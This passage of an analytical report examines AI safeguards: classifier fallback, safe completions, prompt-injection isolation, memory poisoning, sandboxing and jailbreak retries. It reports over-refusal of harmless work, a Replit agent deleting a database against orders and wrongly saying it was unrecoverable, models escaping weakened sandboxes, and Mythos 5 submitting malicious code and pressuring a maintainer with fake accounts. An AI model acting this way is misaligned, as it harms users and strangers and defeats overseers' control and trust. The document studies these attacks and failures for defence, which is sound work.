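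It makes sense for the classifiers to check earlier text in the conversation. If they checked only the latest message, a user whose dangerous question had just been refused could write "go on" and get the answer. But checking earlier text also means that one mistaken flag can affect every later request in the conversation.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to reset the context after a refusal, because otherwise the refusals will continue. Their application can remove the turn that caused the refusal, rephrase that turn or clear the whole conversation. Removing one turn is the narrowest solution, but Anthropic's sample code clears everything. That hardly matters in a short chat, but an agent could lose hours of accumulated context.

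Removing only the flagged text is hard if the user doesn't know which text it was. The refusal names a policy area, such as cybersecurity, and gives a brief explanation, but it has no field that identifies the passage. The teacher could guess that the booklet was responsible. A user whose agent has read forty web pages would have much more trouble, and might reasonably give up and stay on the weaker model. Reporting which file or page triggered the safeguard would make recovery easier for this user, but would also tell an attacker what to change.

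### OpenAI's rerouting

OpenAI introduced a similar system in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) announced that requests with signs of elevated cybersecurity risk might go to GPT-5.2 instead. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity, a precaution it took without definitive evidence that the model could carry out cyberattacks from start to finish.

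OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a monitor with two stages. A fast classifier first decides whether the content concerns cybersecurity at all, and OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of such content. A slower model then reasons about how dangerous the content is. OpenAI tested this second stage on examples that experts had labelled:

| What the monitor judged | Share of risky content it caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
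|---|---|---|
| Users' requests | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About five in eight of the monitor's flags on requests were wrong, as were about three in four of its flags on answers. OpenAI chose hard examples, such as borderline cases and attacks that had fooled an earlier version, so the monitor probably does better on ordinary traffic. Still, a developer who expects error rates close to these has a strong reason to reduce service instead of refusing it.

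The system was designed to degrade service gracefully, but at launch some users didn't know that they had been moved to another model, so the degradation looked secret. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, a programmer describes a session that suddenly became slower and felt different. The programmer turned on detailed logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. One log can't show how common this was, but a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, includes a statement that the company planned to add notices for rerouted users.

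*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the notices had arrived by April, and that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to reroute all of a user's requests until the user verified their identity or the restriction expired. This is much broader than rerouting one request, and GPT-5.2 was worse at programming and more likely to refuse security work. Vaughan also collected complaints from users, including one who had been reorganising the interface of their own program and another who had been preparing an entry for a machine learning competition. These complaints give no error rate, but they show that the monitor could wrongly flag work unrelated to security.

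OpenAI later changed the design. With GPT-5.6, it runs an extra safety check while the user waits. If the check finds the answer safe, the answer continues. Otherwise, the user sees that the content can't be shown. The user may be offered a retry on a faster, less capable model, but the software won't switch models without telling them. The first effect on the user is now a delay, which for most people is a smaller loss than a worse answer. But after many risky-looking requests, the check can temporarily apply to everything a user asks the stronger models, including questions unrelated to security or biology.

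Notebookcheck reports that safeguards on Astra, a still more capable OpenAI model, can slow, pause or end a harmless task. In ChatGPT and Codex, the user can review the flagged action before the work continues. In the API, which other companies' software uses to access the model, the task stops. As with Anthropic, the less disruptive response is the default only in the company's own apps.

### Safe completions

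OpenAI also trains its models to reduce service within a single answer. In a safe completion, the model gives the most helpful answer it can while leaving out what it considers too risky. GPT-5.3-Codex is meant to answer low-risk security questions in full and give safe completions to high-risk ones that could help either attackers or defenders. For plainly harmful actions, such as stealing passwords, it should refuse or steer the user elsewhere.

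Suppose an administrator asks whether a known flaw affects a company's web server and wants a working attack to prove it. A safe completion could explain the flaw, how to check the server's version and how to fix the problem, but leave out the attack. That answer might be all the administrator needs. Under fallback, the weaker model would write the whole answer, including the parts that nobody would object to.

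OpenAI measured how often several models followed its cybersecurity policy, using both harmless and harmful requests. GPT-5.3-Codex followed it more often than GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.1-Thinking. It did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Thinking but was more helpful with legitimate security work. Because the test covers the whole policy, it can't separate the benefit of safe completions from the benefit of refusing the right requests.

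A biology test gives some idea of how much the practice varies between models. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge, the models refused or gave safe completions at very different rates:

| Model | Refusals and safe completions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.1% |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 30% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.3% |

OpenAI says the 30% is why GPT-5.2-Thinking appeared to know less than the other models. When the company decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, it counts refusals and safe completions as correct answers so that it doesn't underestimate what a cautious model can do.

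A safe completion keeps the strong model's quality for the harmless parts of an answer, so it is a narrower intervention than fallback. But it depends on the strong model judging the request correctly, and a user who deceives that model could get its full help. A separate classifier gives some protection, so it makes sense that OpenAI uses both. The model should also say what it left out. Otherwise the administrator might think the answer is complete, and a safe completion would have the same fault as secret degradation.

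### How much users lose

Fallback in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic's figure for the launch of Fable 5, sounds rare. But a session can be a single question or an eight-hour job with hundreds of steps, as cozypet objects in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The difference is large. If each step had a 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, independently of the others, a single question would trigger one in 0.1% of cases. A job of 500 steps would do so with probability

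1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

An early flag does more damage than a late one because the conversation stays on the weaker model afterward. If the classifier fires at step 50 of a 500-step task, the weaker model may do the remaining 450 steps unless somebody switches back. The people who most need a strong model for long tasks are therefore more likely to lose it, and for longer.

Benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do, show the effect by subject. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from several independent testers. Artificial Analysis found that about 8% of the tasks in its general index fell back to Opus 4.8, most of them science questions. Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with fallback and once with every refusal counted as a failure:

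| Test | With fallback | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index, a general measure | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On the science test, Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th, while its general score hardly changed.

The same figures are also the best evidence that fallback works. Fable 5 alone answered 55.56% of the science questions correctly, so at most 44.44% went to Opus 4.8. Falling back to Opus 4.8 raised the score by 37.62 percentage points. If both scores come from the same run, Opus 4.8 must have answered at least about 85% of the diverted questions correctly. For questions of this kind, a scientist who accepted the weaker model lost little, whereas a refusal would have left them without an answer.

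Results on longer tasks are less encouraging. Fable 5 diverted about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of extended work with software. It passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, compared with 15.8% for Opus 4.8. When the safeguards diverted some or all of a task, the pass rate was 17.6%. Fable 5's overall score was 22.0%, behind GPT-5.5 at 24.0%. The diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the others, so the gap between 22.8% and 17.6% can't be attributed to diversion alone. But Opus 4.8's score suggests that replacing Fable 5 lowers performance more on long tasks than on exam questions.

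### Complaints and the case for a strict start

Users objected as soon as Fable 5 came out. *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* (Claburn, 2026) describes customers' reports of blocks on harmless questions. Security researchers were especially unhappy. *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, on the French site Developpez, reports their complaint that simple work such as analysing code kept triggering the filters. Some critics considered this reason enough not to use the model.

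Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew the safeguards would initially block some harmless requests and was working to improve them after the launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* called the caution understandable, because without safeguards Fable 5 could hack as well as a model that Anthropic had decided in April not to release to the public. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* found the visible filters frustrating but consistent with the company's principles, and objected only to the hidden one.

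Better classifiers alone won't settle the dispute, because a defender and an attacker can send the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of asking a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". But fallback makes it much easier to justify starting with strict classifiers. Before the launch, Opus 4.8 was the best Claude model that most customers could use, so a researcher whose request fell back to it got roughly the same help as the week before, with some added delay and annoyance. Users would have lost more if Anthropic had refused those requests outright or held Fable 5 back until the classifiers improved. This justification weakens as competitors release better models and customers come to rely on Fable, because an answer from Opus 4.8 then falls further below what they could get elsewhere. Starting strict is reasonable only if the company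 keeps narrowing what the classifiers flag, as Anthropic has done in biology.

### Refusal and fallback compared

Suppose a classifier flags 100 requests, of which 90 are harmless. Suppose also that for a harmless request, an answer from the strong model is worth 1, an answer from the weaker model 0.8 and a refusal 0. Refusing all the flagged requests would lose 90 units of value on the harmless ones, while falling back to the weaker model would lose 18.

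| Response to the 100 flagged requests | Loss on the 90 harmless ones |
|---|---|
| Refuse them | 90 × 1 = 90 |
| Send them to the weaker model | 90 × 0.2 = 18 |

Fallback avoids four fifths of the loss without any improvement to the classifier. Given the GPQA result, 0.8 is plausible for exam questions, but it is perhaps too high for long tasks.

The example treats each request separately, but a fallback can affect the rest of the conversation. If each harmless user asks k more questions and never switches back from the weaker model, fallback loses 18 + 18k in total. Suppose that users who get a refusal remove the flagged text and continue with the strong model, losing only the first answer. The two policies then lose the same amount when k = 4, and refusal loses less in longer conversations. A service could keep most of the advantage of fallback by offering to return users to the strong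 model once the flagged text is gone.

The example also leaves out the other 10 requests, which are harmful. Fallback gives those users the weaker model's help, which a refusal would not. Since fallback saves 72 units on the harmless requests, it is the better policy only if this help does less than 7.2 units of harm per harmful request, on average. That condition is easy to meet if the users want to write spam. But if one of them wants to make a biological weapon and the weaker model could really help, no plausible saving on the 90 harmless requests would justify the risk.

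Falling back to Opus 4.8 usually gives an attacker little they couldn't already get, because anyone can choose that model from the menu. Opus 4.8 may also refuse the request, which reduces the harm further. Fallback can add more harm when Fable has already done part of the work in the conversation, because the weaker model can build on it.

Anthropic reported that its classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive cybersecurity tasks in launch tests that included no attempts to evade the classifiers. But Anthropic set Fable to block flagged requests in these tests, so Opus 4.8 never answered them. The results therefore don't measure how much help an attacker would still get from fallback. To measure that, a developer would have to run the same tasks with fallback switched on and compare the results with those of the weaker model working alone.

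## Isolating suspect content and agents

Isolation keeps suspect material, or the agent handling it, away from anything it could damage. It is an alternative when switching to a weaker model wouldn't help. For example, if an email may contain hidden instructions, passing it to a less capable model could make matters worse, because that model may be easier to fool.

A quarantine isolates an item after something has raised suspicion, but keeps it available for examination and release. A sandbox limits what an agent can reach before anything has gone wrong. Suppose a company's agent processes invoices that arrive by email, and one email asks it to pay a supplier through a new bank account. Four measures could protect the company:

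| Measure | When it takes effect | What happens | How the company corrects a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Before any email arrives | The agent reads invoices but can't reach the payment system | Someone widens the limits |
| Quarantine | When the email looks suspicious | Software sets the email aside, and the agent handles the rest | Someone examines the email and releases it |
| Deletion | When someone judges the email harmful | The email disappears | Someone restores a copy, if there is one |
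| Shutdown | When the agent itself seems unsafe | All invoices wait | Someone restarts the agent |

If the suspect email is genuine, a quarantine delays one payment, a shutdown delays all of them, and deletion could leave the supplier unpaid without anyone knowing why. Deletion can also destroy evidence, so *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining a suspect item and tracing what it has affected before deleting it. But if nobody ever decides whether to release the item, quarantine has much the same effect as deletion. A sandbox applies whether or not anything looks suspicious, so it also works against attacks that nobody detects, but it restricts the agent during harmless work too.

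### Reading without acting

An agent that reads outside text and can act for the user may mistake something in the text for an order. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting these jobs between two models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools such as email, but never receives the outside text. The quarantined model reads the outside text but has no tools. A controller, an ordinary program, passes material between them and stores each piece of outside text under a label.

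If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model tells the controller to fetch it, and the controller stores it as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1. The quarantined model writes one, the controller stores it as VAR2, and the privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2. If the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't delete anything.

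The quarantined model is closer to a sandbox than a quarantine, since it handles all outside text, suspicious or not. But Willison's design also has a release rule, which lets the privileged model see an answer if software can check it against a fixed list of categories. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a similar design in which a separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it contains an invoice, so even a wrong answer can't carry new instructions.

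Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and one mistake could let untrusted text through. It also doesn't protect the data that the quarantined model extracts. If the user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes, the quarantined model has to find the address. Somebody who can edit the notes could make it return a different one, and the agent would then send the document to the wrong person while following its plan exactly.

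Google DeepMind addressed this gap in 2025 with a design called CaMeL. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program before anyone has read the notes.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, records where each piece of data came from.
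3. When a step requires understanding outside text, such as finding Bob's address, the quarantined model does it.
4. Before an action such as sending an email, the interpreter applies a rule. If the recipient is on the user's trusted list, the email goes out. Otherwise, the software can ask the user to approve it.

CaMeL quarantines data until a rule or a person releases it. Users have to write and maintain the rules, and if they get too many approval requests, they may start approving every one.

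Some leaks remain possible. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses these designs formally and finds that, in the dual-model pattern, hidden instructions can make an answer wrong but can't add an action to the plan. But if a plan takes one action when a private note says yes and another when it says no, anyone who sees the action can work out what the note says, even though its text never left. Tracking where data goes isn't enough to prevent this, because the choice of action reveals the information.

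### What the separation costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL in systems where one agent delegates work to several others. Each of five models faced 949 tasks containing hidden instructions:

| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL on every agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
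| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

On a separate test of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This is partly because the privileged model must write its program before seeing what the tools return. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of every tool's output format to make the comparison reasonable.

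In this benchmark, GPT-5.5 lost some of its usefulness with CaMeL and gained no measured protection, because no attacks had succeeded without it. But the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that in large-scale tests, attackers who adapt to the model have succeeded against every leading model tested. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so it helps a strong model mainly against attacks that the benchmark doesn't include. Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off CaMeL's rules on where data may go, so the results measure the effect of separating the two models and not the burden of approvals.

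In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) compared CaMeL with their own system on AgentDojo, using the model Qwen3-max. They measured running times on a smaller set of tasks.

| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Successful attacks | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 1× |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0% | 12.95× |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0% | 1.63× |

ToolFence derives permissions from the user's request. These cover which tools the agent may use and details such as who may receive a payment. If a step needs a missing permission, a separate judge model can grant it. For example, an agent asked to reply to an email with a named file may have to search a folder that the original permissions left out.

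When Li and colleagues removed the judge in another test, the share of tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% it completed with no defence. The share of successful attacks was 5.1% with the judge and 4.8% without it. This is good evidence for having a release rule, because blocking without one made the agent less useful than leaving it undefended, and barely more secure than blocking with one. The researchers were promoting their own method, so its advantage over CaMeL needs independent confirmation. That concern applies less to the test without the judge, which compares two versions of the same system.

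*Parallax* also separates the model that reasons from the software that acts. Its test sent harmful commands directly to the safeguard, as if an attacker had already taken over the model. The default configuration blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks, and the strictest blocked all of them, about three more.

### Text that changes hands

Isolating each agent separately doesn't protect the whole system. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' examples, a coordinating agent gets details of job applicants from a database agent, has them summarised and passes the summary to an agent that sends messages. The coordinator treats the summary as untrusted, but the messaging agent treats everything from the coordinator as an instruction from its user. Orders hidden in the database can therefore reach the messaging agent as user instructions. Every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL exploited this kind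 of handover.

Their solution gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. With this change, no attack in the test succeeded. Task success fell by a further 3.2 points on average, but by only 0.85 points for the two strongest models. A label that marks text as untrusted has to stay with the text whenever it is passed on.

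### Poisoned memories

Many agents save notes from one session for use in later ones, so a harmful instruction can take effect weeks after the agent reads it. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a supplier's document with a payment procedure that is valid until 30 June. The agent saves the procedure but not the date, and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account.

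The tests covered 310 such cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The harmful memory persisted in 84.2% of cases and caused the intended damage in 50.3%. When asked to clean up afterwards, the agents removed the harmful memory and kept all the necessary ones in only 56.1% of the poisoned cases. The choice of memory system made a difference of up to 41.3 percentage points, so how the software stores memories accounts for much of the problem.

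*memorywire* (2026) describes a tool that treats memories differently according to their source. It removes those from untrusted sources but keeps them restorable. If a memory comes from a trusted source and reads like an order, the tool hides it until a person has reviewed it. The accompanying benchmark scores a recovery method by the share of poison it removes (E), the share of useful memory it keeps (U) and how well it stops the poison from coming back (R):

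score = 2EU / (E + U) × R.

Doing nothing makes E zero, and wiping the whole memory makes U zero, so both score zero. Removing memories by source scored 0.64, the best of seven methods. A detector that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because plausible false facts don't look like attacks. The benchmark has only 30 poisoned memories and comes from the tool's developer.

When a harmful instruction was embedded in a legitimate memory from a trusted source, no automatic method removed it without also destroying useful memories. Deleting the whole memory would also delete the fact it contained. This is the strongest case for quarantine, because a person reviewing the quarantined memory can remove the instruction and keep the fact.

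Agents can still act on a memory after it has been marked invalid. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old policy that permitted something harmful and a new one that forbade it. None of the systems consistently enforced the old policy's withdrawal. Two returned both policies and ranked the old one first in every scenario, and agents then took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. Shen and colleagues built a filter that checks each memory when the agent reads it, but the filter can withhold an old policy only if the memory system reveals that the policy is invalid or if the two policies visibly conflict.

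### Compromised agents and accounts

A safeguard can also isolate an agent or a person. *INFA-Guard* (2026) covers groups of agents that exchange messages, where one compromised agent can mislead the others. It clears an agent it has marked as infected if the agent has no marked neighbours, is far from any known attacker and shows no significant rise in its estimated probability of infection. This rule corrects isolated mistakes, but it can't clear two neighbouring healthy agents that are both wrongly marked, because each has a marked neighbour.

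*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes Google's design for controlling access to company data, which distinguishes between challenges and containments. A challenge requires more evidence before the system allows an action. For example, an employee may have to touch a security key. A containment removes some or all of a person's or agent's access. The system can tighten or relax a containment, and relaxes it if a challenge shows that the alarm was false. An employee can lift some containments by passing a challenge, but others stay in place until the security team has investigated, which may involve interviewing the employee and their manager. Containments triggered by false alarms will therefore probably last longest when the alarms look most serious.

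Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026), in *SENTINEL-RL*, apply the idea of reversibility directly to a company's security team. Their system looks for intruders who move from one computer to another using stolen passwords. It has three levels of authority:

- The AI can gather information by itself at any time.
- It can take reversible measures, such as quarantining an inbox, once a second model has checked the reasoning.
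- A person must approve irreversible or high-stakes measures, such as wiping data or disconnecting a computer.

The system also writes a reversal script for every proposed measure and attaches it to the incident record, where an analyst can run it with one click. Before acting, it tests the measure on a simulated copy of the network to avoid, for example, cutting off a server that every other computer depends on.

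The design is sensible, but Vallabhaneni and colleagues didn't test whether the reversal scripts work. On eight days of network records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, 91% of the system's detections were correct, and it found 87% of the intrusions. The paper is also inconsistent about the second level, since another passage requires a human click for every change to infrastructure. If the AI can act alone, about one in 11 of its interventions might affect an innocent user. The script would be that user's main protection, but unlocking an inbox wouldn't make up for an urgent message that arrived a day late.

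### Who releases an item, and how soon

These designs give the decision to different people or programs:

| What is isolated | Who can release it | On what evidence | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data in CaMeL | The interpreter or the user | The recipient is on a trusted list, or the user approves | Immediately, or when the user replies |
| An action without permission in ToolFence | A judge model | The user's request requires the action | During the task |
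| A memory in *memorywire* | A human reviewer | The content of the memory | When the reviewer reaches it |
| An agent marked by *INFA-Guard* | Software | Its neighbours, its distance from attackers and the trend in its risk | When the software next checks |
| Access under Google's design | The employee or the security team | A passed challenge, or an investigation | Within moments, or after the investigation |
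| An account or inbox in Vallabhaneni and colleagues' system | An analyst | The incident record | One click after the decision |

Automatic release is fast, but it only works when software can check the evidence. Human review can handle harder cases, but only if there are enough reviewers. If a company quarantines 100 items a day and its reviewers can handle 80, the backlog grows by 20 a day. After ten days, 200 items are waiting, and a new one waits two and a half days. To keep waiting times stable, the company has to hire more reviewers, quarantine fewer items or let software release items that were obviously quarantined by mistake.

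A release deadline would also help, but whether to release an item that nobody has reviewed by then should depend on what it is. Releasing a newsletter after a day does little harm, but releasing a changed bank account number would let an attacker succeed by waiting.

### Limits set in advance

A sandbox for an agent usually limits which files it can read or change and which servers it can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, needs both limits. Without network limits, an agent could send out private files, and without file limits, it could undo the limits on its network access.

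Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, need protection too. When Claude Code runs on the web, the keys to the user's code repository stay outside the sandbox, so the agent never has a key it could leak. It can still send changes through a separate program, which holds the keys and checks the destination before passing the request on.

Many sandboxes are also disposable copies of a project. The agent works on the copy, and the user keeps the result or deletes it. But deleting a copy can destroy useful work. *TenonAgent* (Zhang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) removes idle sandboxes to free up memory, but only after saving and checking a record from which the software can rebuild them. If any step fails, the sandbox stays.

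A sandbox protects only what lies outside it. Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with network access can leak anything it can read, and that an agent with permission to edit a project can damage that project. A sandbox may also restrict only some of an agent's actions. Claude Code's built-in sandbox, for example, restricts the commands the agent runs, but not its built-in file tools or its connections to other software. Running the whole program inside a container or virtual machine restricts these too.

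InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic prefers fixed technical limits to relying only on permission requests or the model's training. It also reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures at the boundaries and along network routes it had deliberately allowed. Fixed limits are more predictable than a model's judgement, but people still have to choose them correctly.

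### Fewer approval requests

Without a sandbox, a cautious coding agent has to ask for permission before almost every command. Anthropic notes that people who repeatedly click "approve" may pay less attention to what they are approving. Inside a sandbox, the agent can work without asking, because a mistake can affect only what the user has given it access to. In Anthropic's internal testing, sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84%.

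OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also works in a sandbox, and users can approve a request to go beyond it either once or for the whole session. *Auto-review* describes an option in which a separate agent reviews these requests in the user's place, while the limits on files and networks stay the same. OpenAI separates the two roles because the main agent is trained to finish the task, which can lead it to treat the need for approval as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead.

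OpenAI says Codex stops for human approval about 200 times less often with this option. The reviewer approves about 99% of requests, and after a refusal Codex often finds a safer way to continue, so the user often faces only a slight delay. The approval rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions the reviewer lets through, which matters more than the number of interruptions. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer that approved everything would be right 99.9% of the time.

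The two companies' figures also measure different changes. Anthropic's sandbox removes requests by limiting the damage an action can do. OpenAI's reviewer removes them by replacing a person's judgement with a model's, so its safety depends much more on that model being right.

### When agents delete real data

In the Ars Technica article *Two major AI coding tools wiped out user data after making cascading mistakes*, Edwards (2025) describes two accidents from July 2025 that show what determines whether deleted data can be recovered.

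Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application with Replit's agent when it deleted the live database, although he had told it not to change anything. The agent then told him that the database could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and succeeded, because Replit had kept an earlier version. Replit's chief executive later announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones, which is a sandbox limit.

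In the other case, a user asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some files into a new folder. The tool failed to create the folder but moved the files as if it had, and they overwrote one another. The user had no saved copy and lost the files.

Neither agent was under attack, and both had permission to change the data. The difference was whether a copy existed outside the part of the system the agent damaged. Lemkin's experience also suggests that users shouldn't rely on the agent to tell them whether recovery is possible.

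*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) tested whether backups could restore the files that control an agent's behaviour after deliberate attacks. Ordinary backups could repair ordinary damage, but only protected ones survived an attack that also destroyed the backups the agent could reach. With protected storage, the researchers restored the correct files after all eight attacks they tried.

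Each restoration in the main test also erased one legitimate change, which the researchers had added to measure this loss. In normal use, the average number of files changed per session ranged from 0.15 to 2.09, depending on the type of work. An agent that changes more files therefore needs more frequent backups to keep the loss equally small.

### When the boundary is too loose

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

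The Institute later replayed the scenario. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. A network limit would have kept the attack from reaching the maintainer whatever the model believed.

The maintainer could reject the code, but nobody could fully restore the earlier situation, because a person outside the test had already had to deal with it. A simulated project would have avoided this, but a model may behave differently if it notices the simulation. In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less but also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour had really improved.

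The same doubt affects Anthropic's own results. In November 2026, the company tested how often its models would use files or credentials from outside a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. Pogorelec reports these rates:

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside files or credentials |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

This is a large improvement over Mythos 5, and it makes an accidental gap in a sandbox less dangerous. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a separate test by the AI Security Institute, in which a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

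Even taken at face value, a 3.1% violation rate is too high to run agents without a strong boundary. If every run carried that risk independently, the chance of at least one violation would reach 50% after about 22 runs. Everyday tasks probably lead to fewer violations than these scenarios, but developers run agents far more than 22 times.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 because a research model had gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

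The halt system limits how long agents can keep acting, while the sandbox limits what their actions can affect. An agent that takes one action a second could take 35 more after the halt order, and 1,000 such agents could take 35,000, in addition to anything they did before someone noticed the problem and gave the order. If the agents have no internet access, those actions stay inside a system that OpenAI controls and may be able to restore. With internet access, an agent could publish private data in the first second, and stopping it 34 seconds later wouldn't get the data back.

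## What attackers gain from narrow and reversible safeguards

Narrow, reversible safeguards are easier on honest users, but they may be easier on attackers too. The objection has four steps:

1. Attackers adapt. If a safeguard stops one approach, they try another.
2. A narrow safeguard leaves similar requests open, so they have more approaches to try.
3. A reversible safeguard lets them come back after a failure, so they can keep trying for longer.
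4. Both principles therefore make a successful attack cheaper.

The first three steps are mostly true. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how much a successful attack is worth to the attacker, and on whether a developer can narrow a safeguard without making it miss more attacks.

### Attackers adapt

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with the strongest safeguards it had ever used, but Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reports that the restriction on cyberattacks lasted only days. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

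A public contest in February 2025 gives a better idea of how attackers learn. Anthropic used Constitutional Classifiers to guard a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and challenged people to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Perez and Sharma counted 339 participants who got past at least one question. These participants held more than 300,000 conversations with the model and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on nearly every question in a field.

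Developers can adapt too. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged during the contest, whereas in normal use it could update them against new attacks and investigate people who repeatedly trigger them. Contest participants could also learn from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while somebody trying to make a real weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out.

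Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. Perez and Sharma tried two kinds of attack on Claude Opus 4 while it took a multiple-choice test in graduate-level science. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. Guessing would score about 25%. An attacker who gets through may therefore receive bad advice. But the gap between the two attacks' scores worried the researchers, because it suggests that attackers could find techniques that do less damage to the answers.

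### How retries add up

Suppose each attempt to get past a safeguard has a 0.5% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ.

| Attempts | Chance of success at 0.5% each | Chance of success at 0.05% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 4.9% |
| 500 | 91.8% | 22.1% |

An attacker who can try 500 times has a 92% chance of beating a safeguard that stops 99.5% of attempts. As the table shows, making the classifier ten times harder to beat cuts the chance over 500 attempts to 22%, while keeping the old classifier but allowing only ten attempts cuts it to 5%.

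Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers learn from their failures, so later attempts can be more likely to succeed. Once they find a technique that works, they can usually repeat it or publish it, and the next person may need only one attempt. But repeating a request that a classifier reliably recognises achieves nothing. In an earlier bounty programme that Perez and Sharma ran, participants got an answer to the easiest of ten forbidden questions in more than 30 of the submitted reports and to the hardest in only four, so many failures depended more on the question than on luck.

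The contest produced one universal jailbreak in about 300,000 conversations. At that rate, the chance of finding one in 500 conversations would be less than 0.2%, far below the 92% in the invented example. But the rate averages over people of very different skill, so it is a poor guide to what an expert could do.

Retrying also helps only if the attacker can recognise a success. Perez and Sharma point out that people without scientific training often can't check whether an answer is right. In the bounty programme, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If a dangerous process had ten steps that each required a detailed answer, an attacker with a 60% chance at each step would get all ten with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, since real steps differ in difficulty and a partial answer may sometimes be enough.

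An attacker can run a piece of code and see at once whether it works, while testing an answer in biology may take weeks in a laboratory. The argument about retries is therefore stronger for cybersecurity than for biology.

### Making retries harder

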